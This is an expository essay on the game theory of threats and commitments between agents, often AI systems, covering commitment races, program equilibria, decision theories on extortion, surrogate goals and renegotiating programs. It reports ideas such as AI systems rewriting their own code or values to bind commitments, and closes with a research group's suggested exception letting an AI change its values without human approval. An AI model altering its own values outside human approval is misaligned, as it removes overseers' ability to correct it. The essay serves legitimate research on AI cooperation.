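*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes that fight among agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it threatens anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and a coward, because it gives in to credible threats. If it expects to meet others like itself, it wants to commit before it learns what they have committed to, and wants them to learn of its commitment before they choose. If everyone hurries, two agents may lock themselves into commitments that are disastrous together.

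An agent can move first even if its program was written later. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the other along its own timeline, and what matters is what it knows when it commits. Suppose Bob's program was finished in March and Alice's in June. If Bob's program begins by simulating whatever opponent it meets and then pays if necessary, Alice's program moves first, because its choice is an input to his. Some writers call this order logical time. With grounded programs, it corresponds to whose default action lies at the bottom of the chain of simulations.

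This is why thinking longer can be a disadvantage. Suppose Bob's program works out the payoffs, then predicts what Alice will do, and then chooses. If it commits to refusing after the first step, Alice will leave him alone, provided she responds to his code. If it continues, it may find that she has bound herself, which makes paying its best option. Alice can foresee that it will continue, so she binds herself. As in Brams's paradox, the extra knowledge hurts Bob only because Alice expects him to have it.

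But an agent that stops thinking early may commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she had no way to bind herself to the threat. He also imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullies, but with slightly different definitions of a fair bargain. When they meet, each regards the other's request as bullying, and they go to war.

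An agent in that story has to weigh the benefit of learning more against the risk of learning about someone else's commitment. The agents would do better as a group if they all thought for longer before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier. Kokotajlo expects the problem to be worse for AI systems than for people, partly because a program can bind itself by changing its own code. He thinks it might be a serious problem but isn't certain.

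The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the need to hurry, arguing that an agent can think for as long as it likes if it doesn't simulate the other side before committing. Both sides would then commit in ignorance of each other, and they could soften any clash by choosing proportionate penalties. In the post's example, two agents dividing a pie each demand 51%. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The destruction is limited, and both end up with 47%.

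A few days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, promising to yield to any opponent that became stubborn without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because the exception can't have encouraged those opponents to be stubborn, and it avoids a fight with them. But if enough agents add it, being stubborn becomes advantageous again. The author still thought that proportionate penalties might stop small clashes from escalating.

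They would help Alice and Bob less. Two agents dividing a pie have an obvious middle to aim for, and if both aim for it, they will miss by only a little. Bob has no reason to regard any payment to Alice as the middle, and her button destroys either all of his money or none of it.

### How readable programs end in harm

Two sensible players can submit programs that clash even when neither is in a hurry. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with the Scheduling Game, in which two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting that takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

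| Choices | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 wants slot 1, and player 2 wants slot 2. Player 1 suspects that player 2 has submitted a program that demands slot 2 and yields only to the program "always slot 1". This would be a reasonable choice for player 2, since it exploits opponents who will yield and avoids a pointless clash with those who won't. If player 1 is right, "always slot 1" earns 3, and every other program earns at most 1. Player 2 has the same suspicion about player 1. So player 1 submits "always slot 1", player 2 submits "always slot 2", and they don't meet.

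Suppose player 2's program is either the one that gives way or the stubborn "always slot 2". Player 1 can get 1 for certain by always choosing slot 2. Being stubborn instead earns 3 if player 2 gives way and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice if player 1 thinks the chance of player 2 giving way is more than one in three. Both players can easily be that confident, and if both are stubborn as a result, both get nothing.

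DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium. Each player's program maximizes expected payoff given that player's beliefs about the other's program, but those beliefs may be wrong. "Always slot 1" and "always slot 2" are not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by switching to the other's slot.

The same thing can happen to Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice thinks Bob's program either always refuses or pays only if hers is exactly "always bind". Her best choice is "always bind" if she thinks the chance he will give way is above one in three. Suppose Bob thinks Alice's program either always binds her or spares him only if his is exactly "never pay". His best choice is "never pay" only if he is more than 90% sure she will give way, because he has much more to lose. If both are confident enough to submit these programs, she loses $500 and he loses $10,000.

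All the code in these examples is readable, but the programs read each other only after the players have submitted them, and by then the information is of no use to either program. The mistake lies in what the players expected before they chose their programs, so reading the code afterward can't prevent it. A player who could read the other's program before submitting her own would avoid the mistake, but she would also become the follower and give up her chance of winning.

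Such clashes need not be common. DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But he disputes the argument that they must avoid it because fighting leaves everyone worse off. Fighting does have that result, but an agent that thinks the other will probably back down may decide beforehand that the risk is worth taking. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose letting programs renegotiate when they detect that their choices clash.

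### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposed remedy is to make every commitment tentative for a fixed time. In Chicken, a driver who committed by throwing the steering wheel out of the window would get one chance to take it back. A shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, records when each player publishes a commitment and enforces the rules.

Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice publishes her threat at noon. One second later, before seeing it, Bob publishes a commitment to refuse. Without the delay, Alice would have to carry out the threat. With the delay, each can still withdraw until a minute after publishing. Bob's deadline falls after Alice's, so the rules allow only his final decision to depend on the other's. He decides to withdraw his refusal if she keeps her threat. She keeps it, and he pays her $1,000. If Bob had published first, Alice would have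 withdrawn instead.

The players have to keep their final decisions secret until the deadline. Otherwise Alice could announce after a few seconds that she will never withdraw, and the players would again race to announce first. Each player therefore files the decision as a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can read but anyone can check once the player reveals the original. Anyone who learns a decision too early can cancel the commitment, so a player who leaks a decision to an opponent will probably lose the commitment.

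The protocol chooses a cell in the table at the start of this section by making the later player responsive and preventing the earlier one from responding. The later player has good reason to accept this role. For Bob, withdrawing only if Alice keeps her threat is never worse than standing firm, and it saves him $9,000 if she keeps it.

He could still stand firm, hoping that she will lose her nerve and withdraw. A player who meets many others might do this to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Keeping everyone anonymous would prevent that, but it would also prevent anyone from earning a good reputation. A player could also get around the secrecy rule by stating a decision publicly and paying a trusted third party to file it without revealing the code needed to prove it.

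The system also works only if people make their commitments through it. A threatener who can bind herself more easily elsewhere, with a machine like Alice's, has no reason to accept a delay. Other users could punish commitments made outside the system, but each would prefer to leave that to the rest because punishing burdens whoever does it. Players who already have an advantage in making ruthless commitments would have the most reason to stay out.

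If everybody joined, the protocol would prevent many threats from being carried out, but the result would be just as arbitrary. The faster player would still win, so players would still race to publish first. Bob could publish a general refusal years before anyone thinks of threatening him, but Alice could publish a general policy of making threats just as early. The protocol also sets priority by a shared clock, which doesn't help two agents who have never communicated and know each other only through simulation, because neither has published anything at a time the other could check.

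## Does a theory of rational choice tell the target to refuse?

Once Alice has bound herself, refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying. But if she had known that he would refuse, she might never have threatened him. Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, has rival accounts of which fact should guide him.

Suppose Alice has read Bob's code, predicted that he will pay, connected her machine and sent the demand. Bob can see the machine. Under causal decision theory, he compares what each act would cause. Nothing he does now can change what Alice read or disconnect the machine, so he pays.

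Under evidential decision theory, Bob should choose the act he would be happiest to learn he had performed, counting everything that the act is evidence for. Here he pays under this theory too, because he can already see the machine and his choice gives him no further evidence about it. The two theories can recommend different acts if the machine is hidden. Suppose Alice sends the demand in any case but connects the machine only if she expects Bob to pay, since a refusal would cost her $500 if it were connected. An evidential Bob treats his own refusal as evidence that the machine isn't connected, and he refuses if her predictions are more than 90% accurate. A causal Bob reasons that his choice can't affect whether the machine is connected, so he pays if he thinks the chance that it is connected is above 10%.

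An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, defines a policy as a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. Before any demand arrived, Bob would have seen that a policy of paying leads Alice to threaten him and costs him $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs him nothing if Alice predicts it. An updateless Bob therefore refuses, even with the machine in front of him.

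Functional decision theory, a close relative, usually recommends the same choice for a slightly different reason. Alice predicted Bob by running his decision procedure, so it runs twice, once in her simulation and once in Bob himself. He should choose as though his choice determined both results. If he refuses, the simulated Bob refused too, and Alice had no reason to threaten him.

| Theory | Bob can visibly bind himself before Alice reads his code | Bob sees a connected machine | Bob gets a demand but can't see the machine |
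|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Binds himself to refuse | Pays | Pays if he thinks a connected machine is more than 10% likely |
| Evidential | Binds himself to refuse | Pays | Refuses if Alice is more than 90% accurate |
| Updateless or functional | Will refuse without binding himself | Refuses if Alice is more than 91% accurate | Refuses if Alice is more than 90% accurate |

A Bob who follows causal decision theory might also refuse if he suspected he was the copy inside Alice's simulation, because refusing there would cause her to leave the real Bob alone. But he would have to be more than 90% sure, because refusing costs the real Bob ten times as much as paying.

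### The argument for refusing

The updateless case for refusal has three premises:

1. Alice threatens Bob if she predicts that he will pay, and otherwise leaves him alone.
2. She predicts his policy correctly, whatever it is.
3. Bob can adopt a policy of refusing and keep to it after a demand arrives.

It follows that Bob loses $1,000 if his policy is to pay and nothing if it is to refuse, so he should refuse.

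The second premise can be weaker, as the 91% in the table shows. But if Alice is 99% accurate, she misjudges one refuser in a hundred, and he meets a connected machine. He knowingly gives up $10,000 to avoid paying $1,000. Critics of updateless choice find that absurd. Its defenders answer that he would have bound himself to refuse if given the chance beforehand, and that a rational agent shouldn't need a device to make it do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do.

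Economists and philosophers have argued about the third premise for decades under the name "resolute choice". *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* traces the dispute. The economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1956 that nobody could carry out such a plan without a device to hold them to it, while Mark Machina and Edward McClennen later argued that people could. The paper also points out that, awkwardly, a resolute agent's present decision depends on everything that might have happened in the past but didn't. On the other side, Schwarz examines in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* the intuition that if it is rational to choose a plan, it should be rational to carry it out. Some forms of causal decision theory violate this principle.

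Visible source code makes the third premise easier to accept. A program written to refuse will refuse, whatever theory its author holds. Even an author who accepts causal decision theory would submit it if Alice's program reads the code before deciding whether to threaten. So the choice of theory matters mostly for an agent that must choose its answer after the demand arrives. The first premise is harder to defend because it concerns Alice's policy, which Bob doesn't control.

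### The Blackmail Equation

Stuart Armstrong's post *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes a case in which the threatener wins when both sides have each other's source code. The post gives Armstrong's understanding of a model that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the developers of functional decision theory, presented at a workshop. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. Each would lose 100 if the affair were exposed, and a payment would move 10 from her to him.

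The countess can pay or not pay. The baron chooses one of four tactics, each of which specifies how he will respond in either case. He evaluates each tactic by assuming that the countess will take it as given and do what is best for her.

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the affair whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
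| Reveal the affair only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the affair only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron picks the last tactic, and she pays. Since he never has to carry out the threat, it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. Armstrong remarks that the baron could also threaten to burn down his palace and boil himself in tar, as long as he can commit to it. By the same reasoning, Alice's threat would work just as well if pressing the button cost her $5 million.

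The result depends on several conditions. The baron must act after the countess, so that he can react to her and she can't react to him. He must also be able to commit to a tactic, and she must believe him. For two programs, Armstrong restates the conditions as follows:

- The players exchange source code, and both are rational.
- The countess can only pay or not pay, while the baron's tactics can depend on which she does.
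- The baron expects her to treat his decision as a fixed fact that she can't influence, and she does treat it that way.

Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two agents can't both have it over each other, because each would have to treat the other's decision as fixed while the other was still adjusting it.

Armstrong added a sketch of the two programs. The baron's program gives each of the four tactics to the countess's program and keeps the one with the best result. Her program simulates his only if it hasn't already received his tactic, so the chain of simulations soon ends and each program predicts the other correctly. But the baron's program first checks that she would accept his behaviour as fixed, and the sketch has no instructions for the case where she wouldn't.

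Many comments under the post discussed that missing case. One reader asked why the countess couldn't have already committed never to give in to blackmail. Another replied that whoever commits first wins, so her commitment is useless if his came earlier. A third said that "first" has no meaning here, because each agent's source code already determines what it will do.

Yudkowsky objected that the model described only a countess designed in a particular way. He said she could simply decide not to pay, whatever the baron did, and if the baron's program then failed to get the result he wanted, that wasn't her problem. Yudkowsky thought the most likely resolution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Armstrong agreed that he had listed the conditions under which blackmail works, and said that a countess who met them couldn't reason her way out. When another reader said that only a defective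 decision algorithm would leave her open to blackmail, Armstrong answered that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably separated offers from threats, so every algorithm anyone could design was defective in that sense. A further commenter said that the philosopher Derek Parfit favoured ignoring threats in a world where people are transparent to each other.

Armstrong's own payoffs support Yudkowsky's objection. Suppose the baron tests his four tactics on a countess who never pays. The two tactics under which he stays silent if she doesn't pay give him 0, and the other two give him -100, so he leaves her alone. He wins in the original model because her program adapts to his tactic. The baron also reads her program, and a refusal would deter him, so he satisfies the first premise of the argument for refusing. The model gives the countess no reason to reject that argument.

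### An updateless threatener

A more serious objection is that Alice can be updateless too. Before reading anyone's code, she can compare the policies of threatening only those who would pay and threatening everyone. If she expects targets to adapt to her, threatening everyone is better for her, because they will see that refusing wouldn't stop her and will pay. She then threatens Bob whatever she predicts he will do, so the first premise is false.

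The subgame perfect analysis ruled out such threats because pressing the button after a refusal only costs Alice money. That reasoning doesn't apply to an updateless Alice, who presses because pressing is part of the policy she would have chosen at the start. Updateless choice in effect turns a sequential game into one in which the players choose whole policies at the same time. This removes the conflict between an agent's plans and its later acts, but it leaves more possible outcomes than the subgame perfect analysis did, including both stable outcomes of the commitment game.

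The forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* identifies a class of games without this problem. If all players have the same utility function, meaning that they rank every outcome alike, then everyone being updateless is an equilibrium and gives them the highest possible expected payoff. Such players need a plan that each can work out separately, and the theory supplies one. The result doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently. Alice and Bob are even further from meeting the condition, since her gain is his loss.

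Alice and Bob each choose whether to adapt to the other, and updateless choice gives both the same reason not to. Something outside the theory might favour one side. For example, targets could agree to refuse together, which would make a policy of threatening everyone unprofitable. But threateners have an advantage when they lose less from a clash, as they do here, where Alice loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000.

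One way to restore the asymmetry is to ask how the threatener became stubborn. A driver swerves to avoid a boulder that rolls into the road, because a policy of not swerving wouldn't have kept it away. He might reasonably refuse to swerve for someone who had turned himself into a boulder because drivers swerve for boulders. A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* proposed such a rule for the countess. She would pay only blackmailers who would threaten even someone sure to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. Another reader objected that this meant paying any normal blackmailer. The first replied that normal blackmailers don't bother people they know will never pay, so the countess could safely refuse them.

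To apply the rule, Bob needs to know why somebody wrote Alice's program. He can read in the source code that it will press the button unless he pays, but the code may not show the reason. Someone who makes a threat deliberately has a strong incentive to make it look accidental. And if Alice bound herself without considering Bob's rule at all, applying it correctly still costs him $10,000.

### When priors disagree

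An updateless agent chooses its policy using its prior, the probabilities it assigned before learning anything about its situation. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. He is disputing the idea that superintelligent AI systems will avoid conflict simply by being updateless.

Alice and Bob can each choose the best policy given their own prior and still end up with a carried-out threat. Suppose Bob's prior is that 95% of threateners leave refusers alone and the other 5% threaten everyone. He expects to lose $500 on average if he refuses and $1,000 if he pays, so his policy is to refuse. Suppose Alice's prior is that 60% of targets pay a threatener who ignores their code and refuse one who takes it into account, while the other 40% always refuse. She expects to earn $400 on average if she ignores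 the code and nothing if she takes it into account, so she threatens everyone. When she threatens Bob, he refuses and she carries out the threat.

More information doesn't straightforwardly solve this, because others can exploit an agent that acts on what it learns about them. Soto points out that they could still exploit an agent that learned everything first and then decided which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on those facts, the agent would again be relying on its prior.

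Yudkowsky replied under the post that updateless agents don't have to avoid information. They react to what they learn as their past self would have wanted, so knowledge can't hurt them unless another agent deliberately punishes them for having it, even though doing so leaves that agent worse off. Soto agreed that such agents can learn freely, and said he had described them as "scared" of information as a caricature for lay readers. His point was that they must decide in advance which information may affect their actions, that different priors lead to different decisions, and that no rule works for all priors. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't remove the clash in the example above, since Alice could read all of Bob's code and still follow her policy.

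Another reader suggested that an agent's policy should change in response to its own calculations but not to its observations of the world. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking early. Soto thought it unlikely that every agent would give up the advantage of committing before doing the calculations, and the others could exploit an agent that gave it up alone.

Soto also questions whether greater intelligence would help agents avoid conflict. Some tasks stay equally hard as an agent improves, so it eventually masters them. Beating a copy of oneself at Go doesn't get easier, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks avoiding conflict may be more like the Go game, since smarter agents find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat. This is a reason for doubt rather than a prediction of conflict, and he accepts that cooperation might improve faster than cheating.

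### Refusing just often enough

If Bob can't be sure that Alice will respond to his policy, he may want one that deters her without always ending in ruin when it fails. The popular proposal that DiGiovanni criticised is meant to do this by rejecting unfair demands with some probability. It is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing.

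Suppose the responder thinks an even split is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an even split. If the proposer offers only $1, the responder accepts with probability slightly below 5/9. Always rejecting unfair offers would also deter them, but it would waste the whole $10 whenever two players honestly disagreed about what was fair. Under the probabilistic rule, a small disagreement causes only a small risk of rejection.

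In the threat game, the fair payment is presumably nothing, so Bob has to refuse just over 2/3 of the time to bring Alice's average gain down to zero. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average, which is $3,000 less than if he always refused and $6,000 more than if he paid.

How much the target loses by following the rule depends on how much carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener. In one version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and both regard an average of 2 as fair. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can make that commitment unprofitable by going straight only about 3% of the time. Alice risks much less by making her threat than such a driver does. The table shows how much Bob loses when she ignores his policy, in the original game and two of Baumann's variations.

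| Game | Refusal rate that deters Alice | Bob's average loss if she threatens anyway | His loss if he simply paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 67% | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Pressing costs Alice $5,000 | 17% | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Alice demands only $10 | 2% | $206 | $10 |

Resisting even a $10 demand in this way costs about twenty times as much as paying it. That may be worth it if many threateners read Bob's policy and respond to it, because he then avoids all of their demands. But the rule doesn't make a stubborn Alice less stubborn, so it reduces the damage from a clash of policies without removing the cause of the clash.

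Bob also has to know how much she would lose by pressing the button. If he knows nothing about her payoffs, under the proposal he should refuse outright, which restores the full risk of losing $10,000. If she would lose nothing by pressing it, only certain refusal reduces her average gain to zero. If she would enjoy pressing it, no refusal rate can deter her, though it is then doubtful whether she is making a threat at all.

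### Telling threats from trades

Yudkowsky's advice to respond to offers and not to threats works only if Bob can tell them apart. Like an extortionist, a shop that sells bread makes its behaviour depend on a payment, and a customer who refused every such condition could not buy anything. The definition of extortion used so far relies on a default in which nobody makes a threat. In Alice's case the default is clear, because her button does nothing until she presses it or connects the machine.

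In a less clear case, a child is drowning in a pond, and a stranger who could easily save him tells his mother that he will do so for $1,000. Whether this is extortion or an offer of help depends on the default.

| What counts as the default | If the stranger would otherwise have saved the child | If he would otherwise have walked on |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger does nothing | Trade | Trade |
| The stranger does what he morally ought to do | Threat | Threat |
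| The stranger does what he would do if he thought payment was impossible | Threat | Trade |

Suppose the stranger can predict the mother's policy and responds to it. Under the first definition, she pays a man who would have saved her child for free, and under the second, she refuses a man who then lets the child drown. The third leads her to the right choice in both cases, because it takes into account whether her refusal would change what he does.

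But to apply the third definition, she already has to know how he would respond to a refusal. That is the first premise of the argument for refusing, so calling his demand a threat adds nothing to the argument. Refusing whatever the definition counts as a threat can also turn out badly if the stranger is stubborn. Suppose he would normally have saved the child but has committed to letting the child drown unless she pays, whatever her policy is. His demand counts as a threat, but the child will die if she refuses.

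Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a reason to keep some form of the distinction if other people are watching. Giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas a successful bargain doesn't encourage anyone to do harm. Paying strangers who would otherwise have walked on might even bring more rescuers to the pond. But the benefit of refusing extortion comes from future encounters, so it gives Bob no reason to refuse in a game he plays once with nobody else watching.

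The third definition also gives a threatener a reason to change what she wants. Suppose Alice rewrites her program so that it values pressing the button at $501. Since pressing costs $500, she now gains $1 by doing it, and she would destroy Bob's money even if he couldn't pay her. Her offer to leave him alone for $1,000 now counts as a trade. Bob can call it a threat only by judging it by what she wanted before the rewrite, and if he refuses on those grounds, she presses the button.

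## Can carried-out threats be avoided without deciding who wins?

Bob can rewrite his program's values too. Suppose he makes it try to prevent Alice from burning $499 of her own money exactly as hard as it tries to prevent the loss of his $10,000. Alice can then threaten to burn $499 unless he pays. She has slightly more reason to make this threat than to threaten him with the button, because both threats put the same pressure on his program and burning the money costs her a dollar less. If the program pays, Bob loses $1,000, as before. If it refuses, Alice burns her money, and Bob loses nothing he cares about.

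This change replaces only the outcome in which neither Alice nor Bob gives in, without settling which of them gives in otherwise. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves no player worse off, however the original game would have gone. Alice and Bob could both accept such a change even though they can't agree on who should win.

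### Surrogate goals

A harmless thing that an agent comes to protect in this way is called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in 2017. In his post for the center, Baumann imagines an agent who fears being killed and decides to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal hardly ever affects her other decisions.

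The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives a payoff table for a target who acts through a representative, such as an AI system. Each cell lists the payoffs of the target, the representative and the threatener, in that order.

| | Threat against the real goal | Threat against the surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
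| **Representative gives in** | −5, −5, 5 | −5, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Representative refuses** | −10, −10, −2 | 0, −10, −1.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

The threatener gets the same payoff from both threats if the representative gives in, and loses 0.1 less with the surrogate threat if the representative refuses. The surrogate threat therefore weakly dominates the real one. The representative's payoffs are the same under both threats, so it has no reason to respond to them differently. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target gets 0 under the surrogate threat instead of −10.

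This works only if the threatener believes the surrogate goal is real. It is hard for people to convince each other of this, partly because anyone who has adopted such a goal has a reason to hide it from extortionists. Visible source code largely removes the problem, since Alice can read Bob's program or run it to see how it reacts. The research agenda also suggests a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove one fact without revealing others. Bob could use it to prove that his program has the surrogate goal while keeping secret whether it will pay. If Alice still doubts him, she threatens him with the button, and he is no worse off than before.

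The surrogate threat must also take about as much of Alice's resources as the real one. If it takes more, she has no reason to use it. If it takes much less, she risks less by making threats and will make more of them. Baumann also warns against the opposite mistake of making threats less profitable, which gives threateners a reason to punish the change by attacking what the target really values.

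*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) makes the surrogate threat cost the threatener as much to carry out as the original. In its example, a business rival who would otherwise threaten to spend $100 on negative advertisements can threaten to burn $100 instead. Because the costs are equal, she is indifferent between the two threats and might still choose the advertisements. The target could discourage this by having his agent give in slightly less often to the original threat, but that would change how the agent treats a rival who hasn't noticed the surrogate goal.

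Bob may not know how much pressing the button would cost Alice. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models threateners who know this better than their targets do, for example because they know how third parties would react. Suppose Bob thinks the cost could be as low as $100. To be sure that Alice prefers the surrogate threat, he has to let it cost her only $99. But if she risks only $99 to gain $1,000, his program must refuse at least 91% of the time to deter her, compared with 67% when she risks $500. Bob can be more certain that Alice will choose the harmless threat if it costs her less, but she is then harder to deter from making one.

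Finally, Bob's program has to be as ready to pay as it was before. If it refused every surrogate threat, Alice would go back to threatening him with the button. Bob will still be tempted to make it refuse, because he loses nothing when Alice burns her money.

The program might also repeat the trick. It now cares about the $499, so it has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal to protect that one. Each new goal has to be slightly easier to threaten than the last, so a long series of them could make extortion much easier. Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, thought this instability ruined it. Baumann thinks the agent could commit not to change its goals again. He adds that an updateless agent can follow a policy of acting as if the surrogate mattered, without changing its goals.

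Even a perfect surrogate goal leaves Bob open to extortion. His program still pays whenever it would have paid before, as Baumann acknowledges.

### Programs that renegotiate

With a surrogate goal, the target changes his values before anyone threatens him. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead let both players' programs look for a better outcome after finding that they are about to clash. Their renegotiation programs have two parts. One is a default program, which is what the player would otherwise have submitted. The other is a renegotiation function, a rule that replaces an outcome with one at least as good for both players. A renegotiation program reads its opponent and then follows these steps:

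1. Check whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and take the resulting action.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the two functions give the same result, play this player's part of it. If they don't, take the action that the default program would have taken against the other default.

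When both assistants in the Scheduling Game insist on their own slots, the functions could replace the missed meeting with a meeting in slot 3. Each player would then get 1 instead of nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a player who worries about looking weak still does no worse by being willing to renegotiate, whatever it expects the opponent to do. They compare any program with a version of itself that can renegotiate. If the opponent can't renegotiate, or wants a different replacement, the new version does exactly what the old one would have done. If both can renegotiate and want the same replacement, the player gets at least as much as before.

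This argument assumes players are certain that, when no renegotiation takes place, the other program will treat a renegotiation program just as it would treat the default program inside it. This assumption can fail even though the two behave identically in that case. Tennenholtz's program, which punishes every text that differs from its own, would cooperate with an exact copy but punish the same copy with a renegotiation step added. The result also shows only that players lose nothing by renegotiating, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that indifferent players will choose to renegotiate.

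### What Alice and Bob can be sure of

Suppose Alice's default is to commit to her threat whatever Bob does, and Bob's is to refuse. Her renegotiation function replaces the carried-out threat with payment, and his replaces it with no threat. Both players would prefer either replacement to the carried-out threat, but the replacements differ, so the programs go back to their defaults and Alice carries out the threat. The players still disagree, but now about which improvement to use, which researchers call the selection problem.

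DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by having each program name a set of acceptable outcomes rather than just one. If the two sets overlap, a rule known to both players picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each program can also make its set depend on how the other program chooses its set. Otherwise, a player who included a modest outcome in case the opponent was tough might end up with it against an opponent who would have accepted an outcome better for that player.

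DiGiovanni and colleagues then prove that, under suitable beliefs, each player is willing to use a program that secures at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the proof, each player adds certain outcomes to their own set. These outcomes give the player at least that lowest payoff, and give the opponent only the larger of the opponent's own lowest payoff and what the opponent would have got anyway. Because the additions don't reward an opponent for holding out for more, they assume that the opponent won't respond by withdrawing other offers.

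With the demand fixed at $1,000, the efficient outcomes of the commitment game are payment, no threat, and any lottery between the two. Alice's lowest payoff among these is 0, and Bob's is −1,000. So if the defaults lead to a carried-out threat, Bob adds every outcome in which Alice gets exactly 0 and he loses at most $1,000. Alice adds every outcome in which Bob loses exactly $1,000 and she gets at least 0. The only outcome they both add is that Bob loses $1,000 and Alice gets nothing.

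Bob could produce that outcome by burning $1,000, which would remove the harm but lose him as much as giving in to the extortion. If the players can't burn money, they need a lottery over the outcomes of the commitment game. Only one lottery gives the right average payoffs, and under it Alice still carries out the threat 9.5% of the time, the highest rate that any program equilibrium of that game allows. The guarantee covers average payoffs, so it removes the harm completely only if the players have a milder way to waste money.

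The guarantee protects Bob even less if Alice can demand any sum up to $10,000. Handing over all his money is then also an efficient outcome, because any outcome better for him is worse for her. His lowest efficient payoff falls to −10,000, the same as if the threat were carried out, so the guarantee saves Alice her $500 and gives Bob nothing. This is true even if she would never demand so much, because the definition counts every efficient outcome, however unlikely. Bob would be safer if his program were physically unable to send more than a small sum.

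Repeating the renegotiation doesn't reliably help. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in bargaining games players may end up barely above the guaranteed payoffs, even if every round makes both of them strictly better off. Each player may offer very little before the last round because they expect the other to concede almost everything in it.

### Does a softer landing invite threats?

The guarantee changes what Alice and Bob risk by being stubborn. Suppose the demand is fixed at $1,000, and both know that their programs will replace any carried-out threat with the guaranteed payoffs. The commitment game then looks like this.

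| With the guarantee | Bob would pay | Bob would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice binds herself** | 1,000, −1,000 | 0, −1,000 |
| **Alice does not bind herself** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice no longer risks anything by making the threat. Before, Bob could deter her by refusing two times in three. Now she gains on average if there is any chance that he will pay, and she loses nothing if he is certain to refuse. Once she has bound herself, Bob has no reason to pay, since he loses $1,000 either way. If he could deter her before and she now makes the threat, he is worse off than he would have been without the guarantee.

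This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares programs that can renegotiate with programs that have the same defaults but can't. The theorem doesn't show that players would choose the same defaults if they knew that a clash would harm them less. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It notes that an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder against a program that offers this fallback. Making the offer conditional might prevent that, but the Center hasn't formally confirmed that this works.

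The Center expects agents to take part in such schemes only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. It considers two possible versions of this condition. The first requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part, and the second requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had never expected the opponent to take part. The second is harder to meet, because even an agreement that an agent only foresees can influence it. Nobody has yet established which version is needed.

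Surrogate goals avoid half of this problem, because burning $499 hurts Alice almost as much as pressing the button, so her reasons for caution hardly change. If Bob first gives his program the surrogate goal and then lets it choose a policy, it chooses as though $10,000 were at stake. But if he chooses the policy himself, knowing that he loses nothing by refusing, he will make the program refuse, and Alice has reason to return to the button.

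For this reason, surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The Center worries that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war left no humans to ask, the system could never adopt one, so the Center suggests an exception for that case.

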